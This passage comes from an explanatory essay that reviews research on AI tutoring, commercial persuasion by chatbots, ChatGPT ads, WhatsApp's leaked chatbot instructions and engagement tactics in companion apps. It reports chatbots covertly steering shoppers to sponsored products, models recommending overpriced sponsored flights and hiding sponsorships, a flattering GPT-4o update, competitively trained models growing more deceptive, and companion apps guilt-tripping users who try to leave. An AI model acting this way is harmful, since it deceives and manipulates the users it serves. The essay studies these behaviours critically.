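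A rough calculation supports this. Across all the courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If the assistant harmed only the 15% who used it, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average. A loss that large would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%, which a few sessions with a chatbot are unlikely to do.

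The assistant could have affected other students indirectly if instructors changed their teaching in response to it. But only 30 instructors were randomly assigned, so a few strict graders in one group could also have made a large difference. A few instructors could have skewed online participation too, since it depends partly on how many activities they set. The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but better evidence that instructors, like most people, tend to keep the default.

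### Does the type of help explain the difference?

The two trials also differed in the students' age, the subjects, the country and how they measured learning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the assistant's behavior. Whether students used the AI at all probably did matter. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, cites a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. In Sierra Leone, where teachers made Gemini part of the lesson, 69% of pupils used it for at least the 12 hours the researchers requested.

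University students can benefit from AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that tools designed by instructors raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams where students couldn't use AI. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains. The AI tutors planned lessons and set practice problems as well as answering questions.

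Studies that change one part of a tutor are more informative about design. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choosing the order of practice problems for each student raised exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school students. Their most promising results came when the AI was part of a program that required several correct answers in a row, but even then the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

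The main results vary widely with the way people got help:

| Study | Type of help | Effect on later scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Tools designed by students' own instructors | 0.32 higher |
| Google and Fab AI | Guiding questions, in lessons led by a teacher | 0.26 higher |
| Fischer and colleagues | A tutor available throughout, compared with one available only after reading | 0.21 higher |
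| Grace Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Instant correct answers beside each problem | 0.20 lower |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | An optional assistant that answered directly by default | 0.37 lower (course grades) |

The evidence fits the idea that people learn more when an AI leaves some of the thinking to them, but gives less support to making the AI hard to reach. Students in the German experiment by Fischer and colleagues learned most when they could get help at any time, and pupils in Sierra Leone had access to Gemini throughout the exercise. Easy access seems to help when the AI is a good tutor, but it can get in the way of practice when the AI gives finished answers.

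### Does anyone profit from overreliance?

These experiments mostly measured what users gained or lost, not what the provider earned. They can show that easier AI help may leave users worse off, but not that a company steered anyone.

It isn't obvious that overreliance is profitable for AI companies. In Sierra Leone, the average conversation between pupils and Gemini contained about 15 messages in total. Giving the answer straight away might have taken two and used less computing power. A company with flat subscriptions could therefore save money by giving answers instead of teaching, whereas a company that sells advertising might prefer longer conversations. If people who stop practising come to need the product, they may also be more likely to renew their subscriptions, but that would take months to show up.

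*ChatGPTs 'Helpful' Suggestions Are Actually a Design Problem* argues that friction conflicts with companies' interests, because seamless help probably increases use and renewals. That is plausible for a tool people use to finish work quickly. But Google itself built Guided Learning, and classes in Sierra Leone used it for about 15 hours on average, three more than the researchers had asked for. Teachers said pupils were eager to use it, though an adult with a deadline might have switched it off.

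Friction also takes users' time, even when it works. A check that adds five seconds to each of 100 answers takes a little over eight minutes in total. That is worth it to prevent one wrong dose, but not to prevent one bland sentence in an email. Companies could limit the checks to important decisions, although the biology result suggests that a warning in one place can discourage people from using good help in another. If the checks appear too often, people may learn to click through them without reading, as many already do with cookie banners.

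## Can a chatbot steer purchases without the user noticing?

People who accept a chatbot's answers without checking them may accept its shopping advice just as readily. A company that earned a commission on sales could have its chatbot recommend whatever paid best. One paper from April 2026 measured whether people follow a chatbot that is promoting certain products, and another from the same month measured whether AI models will favor a sponsor over the user when a company suggests doing so.

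### An experiment with book readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. They didn't know that the software had randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored". No publisher had paid for this. Because the selection was random, these books were on average as good and suitable as the others, so people choosing freely would have picked one about 20% of the time.

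Some participants used an ordinary search page that showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which looked up five suitable books at a time, one of them sponsored. The researchers used five models, assigned at random: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. All the chatbots listed the sponsored book first, but the researchers gave them different instructions about what to say.

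| Version | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Listed them first and described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Tried to talk people into choosing them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, persuasion with labels | Did the same, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
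| Chat, concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing search with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did not significantly change how many shoppers chose one, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Telling the chatbot to persuade shoppers raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. All five models were about equally persuasive.

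The chat format therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The placement and persuasion versions had the same text box and row of book covers, and differed only in an instruction that users couldn't see. Someone who inspected the screen for dark patterns, as regulators did with Robinhood's app, would have found little difference between them.

### How the chatbots persuaded people

The researchers let the models choose their tactics, then compared how each chatbot described sponsored books and other books in the same conversation. The persuading chatbots almost always used superlatives and emotional language for the sponsored book, and often explained why it suited that particular reader. They wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about the others, but rarely made things up.

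The chatbots also played down the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them with little enthusiasm. These two tactics predicted sponsored choices better than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, and the chatbots might have added more caveats when users already favored the sponsored product. But if the tactics did influence users' choices, a rule against exaggerated claims would miss much of the persuasion, because it wouldn't cover how chatbots describe the alternatives.

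A user would find it hard to notice steering in a single conversation. Someone who sees one warm description and four lukewarm ones may reasonably conclude that the warmly described book is better. To detect the steering, they would have to know what the chatbot would have written without the instruction to favor that book.

After choosing, participants said whether anything had seemed biased and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score in the table is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting people who reported no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasion version reported any bias, but most of them could name the right book.

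When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6% of people reported bias. The researchers' figures imply that about 10% suspected bias even when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, so concealed persuasion made perhaps one more person in 20 suspicious. It made about one more in seven choose a sponsored book.

### Were the readers worse off?

The researchers let everyone keep their book or take $1 instead. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, but only 30% to 39% of people in each version kept theirs. The differences between versions were not statistically significant. If persuasion had left people with books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar.

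The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, 3.2 points with placement in chat, and an insignificant 1.2 points with search. If about 35% had kept their book at first, a five-point fall means that roughly one in seven of them changed their mind, while the rest kept their choice even though they now knew the chatbot had pushed it.

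Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. This complicates the claim that the chatbots harmed anyone, but the $1 offer is a crude test. Someone might get $3 of enjoyment from the sponsored book when the one they would have chosen freely would have given them $6. They would turn down the dollar for either book, so the test misses the $3 loss. People also made both decisions before reading the book, when the chatbot's praise may still have been affecting how much they expected to enjoy it.

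Readers in the experiment also had little to lose, because they paid nothing for the book and the sponsored titles were no worse than the others. A real sponsor might be a good publisher that few people have heard of, or a seller whose product does badly on its merits. The result is strong evidence that a chatbot can shift choices towards the options a company prefers, but the experiment didn't measure how much people would lose when those options cost more or suit them less.

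Real shoppers might also be harder to persuade. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, but someone buying a laptop can read reviews and has more reason to. However, a real company could promote the products each person seemed most likely to buy instead of picking them at random, which might make persuasion more effective.

### Do "Sponsored" labels help?

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, and American law already treats some unlabeled advertising as deceptive. In 2020, for example, the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings as objective but based them on what companies paid.

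In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book when shown a warning and prominent labels, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference was not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to none. The labels may have helped some people, but most still chose a sponsored book.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. This seems plausible, because a label on one book shows that it is sponsored but not that the chatbot has been lukewarm about the other four for the same reason. The models hardly changed their tactics when there were labels, and they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The notices about defaults described earlier had a similar weakness, since they disclosed the influence without removing it.

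The detection score of 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who had read a warning. This may be partly because some of them didn't consider open promotion to be "bias", in which case more people noticed the labels than the score implies. Their choices are better evidence than their survey answers.

### Will models favor a sponsor?

A company can use a chatbot to steer purchases unnoticed only if the model follows instructions to do so. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with system prompts, the instructions that the company running a chatbot gives the model and that users normally can't see. No human users took part. The researchers wrote the users' requests and recorded how 23 models responded, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

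They identify seven situations in which the user's interests conflict with the company's. A chatbot may:

- recommend a more expensive sponsored product over an equivalent one
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative
- slant a comparison with lies or flattering language
- fail to disclose a sponsorship
- leave out a sponsored product's flaws
- send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself
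- recommend a sponsored service that is likely to harm the user

In the main test, a travel company's chatbot had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The system prompt suggested giving priority to certain airlines, but the researchers worded it so that the model could decline. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, averaged over types of user and reasoning settings.

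Such a recommendation can cost the user far more than it earns the company. Suppose one flight costs $200 and the sponsored one costs $390, and the company gets a 10% commission on the sponsored flight. If the user follows the advice, they pay $190 more and the company earns an extra $39. Unlike the books, the flights differ in a way that clearly matters to the user.

This may also help explain why the models differed so much here, while all five in the book experiment behaved alike. In the book experiment, the models had direct instructions to persuade people, and the sponsored books were no worse than the rest. Here, selling an overpriced ticket was only a suggestion, which gave the models more freedom to refuse, and the high price gave them more reason to.

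The table shows how four well-known models behaved in four of the tests. The undisclosed sponsorship figures cover only answers that mentioned a sponsored flight when the user had asked to book a different one. These figures vary with the type of user and the reasoning setting.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship | Mentioned a sponsored study service after solving a mathematics problem | Suggested a sponsored payday lender |
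|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35% to 38% | 47% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81% to 99% | 0% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65% to 74% | 39% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95% to 100% | 25% | 0% to 1% |

No model was best at everything. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the payday lender, which makes expensive short-term loans to people in financial trouble. But when it brought up a sponsored flight, it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. That omission may matter less than it seems, because the company running the chatbot can put a label on the screen whatever the model writes, which is easier than correcting a slanted recommendation.

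Wu and colleagues found no false statements from the models about the flights' prices, durations or stops, and every model solved the mathematics problem before it mentioned a study service. Most models also gave the price of the sponsored flight. As with the books, the risk comes more from how models select and frame true statements than from lies.

### Richer users got worse advice

The researchers hinted at users' wealth through details such as their occupation. On average, models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% to users who seemed poor. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and two for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper gives conflicting figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but all show a large gap in the same direction.

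The models may have been considering the user's welfare, since an extra $190 does less harm to a rich person than to a poor one. But wealthy users still get nothing for the extra money, and neither group would know that the advice depended on how wealthy they seemed. Letting models reason before answering widened the gap by making them more likely to recommend the expensive flight to wealthy users and a few of them less likely to recommend it to poor ones.

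In a follow-up test, the researchers told the models exactly how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the company would earn, from 1% to 20%. They fitted an equation to each model's recommendations:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* − *β* × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + *γ* × commission in dollars

Log-odds express probability on a scale where zero means an even chance and a positive number means more likely than not. *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, *β* is how strongly the cost to the user lowers the log-odds of that recommendation, and *γ* is how strongly the commission raises them. Most models responded to the user's cost, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. They seem to have followed the suggestion to favor sponsors without giving much weight to how much the company would earn. However,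 some models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could make little difference.

Even when the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one about 21% of the time on average, and weaker models accounted for most of these recommendations.

One extra line in the system prompt may not be enough to fix this. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that added such an instruction would still have to check that it worked.

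### Ads in ChatGPT

Sam Altman said in 2024 that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he saw ads as a last resort. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 January that OpenAI would start testing ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers, and the test began in the United States on 9 February.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ads that appear to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Education plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Each ad is labeled "sponsored" and kept separate from the answer. During the test, OpenAI chose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads. For example, someone planning meals might see an ad for grocery delivery.

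OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It also says it doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health and politics. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked their ads but can't read conversations.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Only Free and Go users see the ads, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, confirmed in October.

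Neither experiment tested this design. In both, the company told the model that wrote the advice to favor sponsors, while OpenAI says ads don't affect what ChatGPT writes. Both also used older models than the one Free and Go users now get.

The nearest equivalent to ChatGPT's ads is the version of the book experiment that only listed sponsored books first, which had no clear effect compared with search. That result is little reassurance, because the researchers promoted random books, while OpenAI picks ads to match what someone is discussing. On the other hand, ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear outside the recommendations, so people may find them easier to ignore.

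In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a newer ad format that more closely resembles the persuasion tests, with selected American advertisers. Schwartz (2026) explains in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that someone who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the business, ask it questions, and follow a link to the business's website. OpenAI says this conversation is separate from the original chat and from ChatGPT's independent answers.

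This resembles the labelled persuasion version, in which 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. The comparison is loose, though, because people open a Sponsored Agent deliberately and know which business is behind it, whereas participants in the book experiment were talking to what looked like a general adviser. It would be useful to know whether people who go back to ChatGPT after talking to a Sponsored Agent remember which one told them what.

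### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

Users can rarely check what a company has told its chatbot, but a mistake at Meta's WhatsApp exposed an example in October 2026. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes 102 blocks of text that didn't appear on the screen, spread across 80 of 545 WhatsApp help pages. Saltman works for Redact, which sells privacy tools, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the Internet Archive kept copies of the pages, and WIRED checked archived copies itself before reporting the story, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

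Most of the instructions were harmless. One block covered people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. It directed the chatbot to explain that WhatsApp would eventually delete the account automatically, which can take up to a year for an inactive account in the United States. It also directed the chatbot not to suggest using another phone with an active number, and included the line "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." If someone mentioned lawyers or legal action, another block directed the chatbot to suggest consulting a legal professional and not to discuss privacy laws, even if the user brought them up.

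WhatsApp told WIRED that these were instructions for its customer support chatbot and that a bug had made them appear in the help pages. It said it wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. By 18 October, it had removed the text.

WhatsApp's explanation is reasonable for the second block, since many companies would tell human support staff much the same thing. It is less convincing for the first, because telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp's own European privacy policy states that users can complain to one. Microsoft similarly left the cheaper plan out of its emails about Copilot.

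Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that a large company told a chatbot to withhold an option that some users would want to know about. Outsiders learned of this only by accident, and Rijo asks how long the instructions had been live. The instructions had nothing to do with purchases, and they don't show what the chatbot told people.

### Companies that carry ads, and companies that refuse

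OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they pay for free and cheap access to ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week. It also says an ad can help someone who is already comparing products find one they would have missed. People who dislike ads can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, announcing that Claude would have no ads. It argued that advertising could give a company a reason to steer users towards products when they ask for help, for instance when someone mentions trouble sleeping. Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would, since it earns most of its money from businesses. Its promise covers only its own app, so a travel company could still use Claude with its own system prompt. In the flight test, Claude 4.5 Opus went along with the sponsor 28% of the time.

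Google was less definite. Fortune reported that in January, two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. It did not rule out adding them later.

Critics differ mainly over what would make advertising safe. Salvi and colleagues consider labels necessary but far from sufficient when the persuasion is part of the conversation. They suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors examine system prompts, or limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use. OpenAI says it already separates its answers from its ads, which would meet the first proposal.

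Wu and colleagues want each company to prove that its own chatbot puts users first, because models vary so much that one company's good behavior is weak evidence of another's. They also question the argument about access, since a chatbot with ads may be substantially less useful than one without them. This objection is fair for a chatbot that slants its advice, but it applies to ChatGPT only if OpenAI's promise not to slant advice is false, or if the ads themselves lead people to buy worse products.

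### What would test the promise of independent answers?

OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the ads, because users can't report a bias they haven't noticed. In the book experiment, people in all the chat versions were more satisfied than people who used search, including those whose chatbot was secretly working for a sponsor.

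A better test would compare the answers themselves. Researchers could open many free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask the same shopping questions in all of them. If ads don't affect the answers, ChatGPT should recommend advertisers' products equally often in both groups. Comparing Free with Plus would be less informative, because Plus users can get a different model.

This comparison would miss any favoritism towards advertisers that affected every account. Researchers could look for it by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after the company starts advertising. But a company might start advertising because it has just launched a popular product, which would lead ChatGPT to recommend it more often anyway. Advertisers could solve this problem by switching their campaigns on and off on randomly chosen dates.

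Neither test could detect whether advertising had influenced how OpenAI trains its models. Suppose the company tests two versions of a model and keeps the one that brings in more ad revenue. That version may discuss products more often or end its answers in ways that make ads more tempting, even though it has no access to ads and favors no particular advertiser. Every account would then get the same slightly commercial answers. OpenAI says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. Outsiders could check this only if they could see whether ad revenue is among the measurements the company uses to choose between versions.

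## Do AI products try to keep people using them?

A company that keeps whichever version of a chatbot people return to most often can end up with one that pressures people to keep using it, even if nobody designed it to. But people also return to products because they are good, so frequent use alone isn't a sign of a problem.

Designers can prolong use deliberately by adding notifications, streaks or suggested next questions. Training can also give a model habits that prolong use, such as flattering people or ending every answer with an offer to do more. And someone may spend hours with a chatbot because it is helping them with a long task. A company's usage figures look much the same in all three cases. Notifications are fairly easy to study, because the company can switch them off for half its users. A habit from training is harder to isolate, because it affects everything the model writes.

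As described earlier, longer use tends to raise income from ads but lower the profit on a flat subscription.

### How a model can learn to hold people's attention

Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things OpenAI considers when choosing those signals.

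Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans and click "thumbs up" on 10% of honest criticisms and 14% of answers that praise the plan. Training on those clicks pushes the model towards praise, even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Choosing between finished models can have the same effect. If 62% of people return the next day to one version and 60% to another, the company may release the first without knowing whether it gives better answers or just offers to continue more often.

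Ratings of single conversations can also mislead a company about what people will want a month later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the person.

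After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and over the month people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. Yet those who had talked to a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, each by about 6 points.

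About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one raised this share by about 4 percentage points, or one extra case for every 23 people. Most of the people who showed this pattern would therefore probably have shown it with a colder AI too.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

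On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

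Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives a less innocent account. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to return to it daily. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too prone to prolonging conversations and set up an internal channel to discuss the flattery. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statement that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag flattery. According to The Decoder, the investigation also found that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success.

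Both accounts suggest that a model can become flattering without anyone asking for it. But people at OpenAI had a warning before they released the flattering model, and they gave more weight to the usage data. Neither account shows that OpenAI made money from the flattery. ChatGPT had no ads at the time, so extra messages from free users cost the company money unless they led to subscriptions later.

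OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. But some users had grown fond of GPT-4o. When the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune estimated was perhaps 100,000 people. Some protested that its replacement was cold.

### Training models to win people over

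*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train a model purely to beat a competitor. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. They wrote two versions of each text, and another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 people with their own life stories who picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models to imitate the winning versions and, in the method shown here, to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

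The models had explicit instructions to be truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for false or misleading claims, and human raters confirmed that its judgments were accurate.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
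| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, though it remained uncommon. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

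The table only partly fits the idea that the models learned to make false claims because those claims win. Qwen misdescribed products more often after training but won almost no extra contests, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. In some cases the training may simply have made the models less accurate.

A simulated customer also never receives the product, so it can't discover that the pitch was false, ask for a refund or warn anyone else. El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that the sales gain wasn't just a quirk of GPT-4o mini, but it covers only one model and one task. The simulation also measured preferences between messages, not continued use of a product, so it supports the concern about prolonged use only indirectly.

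### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving instead of closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports goodbyes in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some very long ones. A company could use a goodbye as a chance to keep someone talking.

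To test whether companion apps manipulate users who try to leave, researchers said goodbye 200 times in each of six popular apps, each time after four exchanges of messages. GPT-4o wrote the earlier messages, so no real users took part. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for instance, it made the user feel guilty, hinted that they would miss something, or ignored the goodbye. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

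De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish shows that the designers' intentions matter. The other five apps sold premium extras, and three of them carried ads, so they had more to gain from longer use. But the audit can't show who or what produced the pressure to stay. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model playing a possessive boyfriend may beg someone to stay because it is imitating similar characters in fiction.

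In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants were then free to leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one, and said how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

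| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
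| Begs the user not to leave | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people talking longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Guilt explained none of them, although the researchers note that guilt may need a relationship longer than 15 minutes. In the 250 continued conversations they read, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to go, and many kept replying just to be polite.

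An extra minute and a half is a small loss, and the participants were paid. The last column is more worrying because the hint about one more thing, which worked best, didn't make people want to quit the app. The mild dark patterns in the identity-theft experiment provoked no such backlash either. Begging and grabbing did make people want to quit, so a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to stop using those tactics.

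### Are heavy users worse off?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. An early version of the paper reported some benefits from voice, but Fang and colleagues say in a revised summary that they detected no significant effects from any of these conditions.

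The researchers found that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but they didn't assign anyone to heavy or light use, and every participant used a chatbot.

Heavy users can be lonelier than others even if the chatbot is helping them. Suppose lonely people score 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 30. The lonely people talk to a chatbot for an hour a day, which lowers their score to 55, while the others hardly use it. In a survey, heavy users would then score 25 points lonelier than light users. Adjusting for people's starting scores removes much of this problem, but not all. If someone's relationship ends in the second week of a study, the breakup may make them lonelier and also lead them to talk to a chatbot more.

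*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling disconnected. Folk told 404 Media, in *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, that the effects on isolation were small, and warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could explain it.

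*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged had lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. But the study measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they already had less company. The link through in-person time was also weak, with wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation in intensity of use. In addition, 63% of the original participants had dropped out by the follow-up.

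Trials that randomly assign people to a chatbot or to something else give better evidence about cause. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some messaged a supportive chatbot, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in the other two groups. For easing loneliness, the chatbot was no worse than a journal, but it would be a poor substitute for a person.

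A wellbeing app may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, the app that never pressured people to stay. Over a semester, loneliness fell faster among students with access to the app than among those without it. In the British trial, by contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm AI made no measurable difference to emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one. People assigned to discuss personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics.

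The concern is about heavy use, but none of these trials randomly varied how much people used a chatbot. Researchers could do that by paying a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down for two months. They would need a large group, because the average effect could be close to zero even if a few people were seriously harmed. Families have sued AI companies over the deaths of young users, and a trial with a few hundred healthy adults would probably include nobody at similar risk.

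### What companies say about time spent

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example pop-up had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which clearly ends the conversation.

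OpenAI's denial that it optimizes ChatGPT for time spent fits a business that depends on subscriptions, but the company published it six months before it began testing ads in ChatGPT. In the same post, OpenAI said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do reflect usefulness, but people also returned more often to the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company can therefore ignore time spent and still favor models that encourage attachment if it judges them by return visits.

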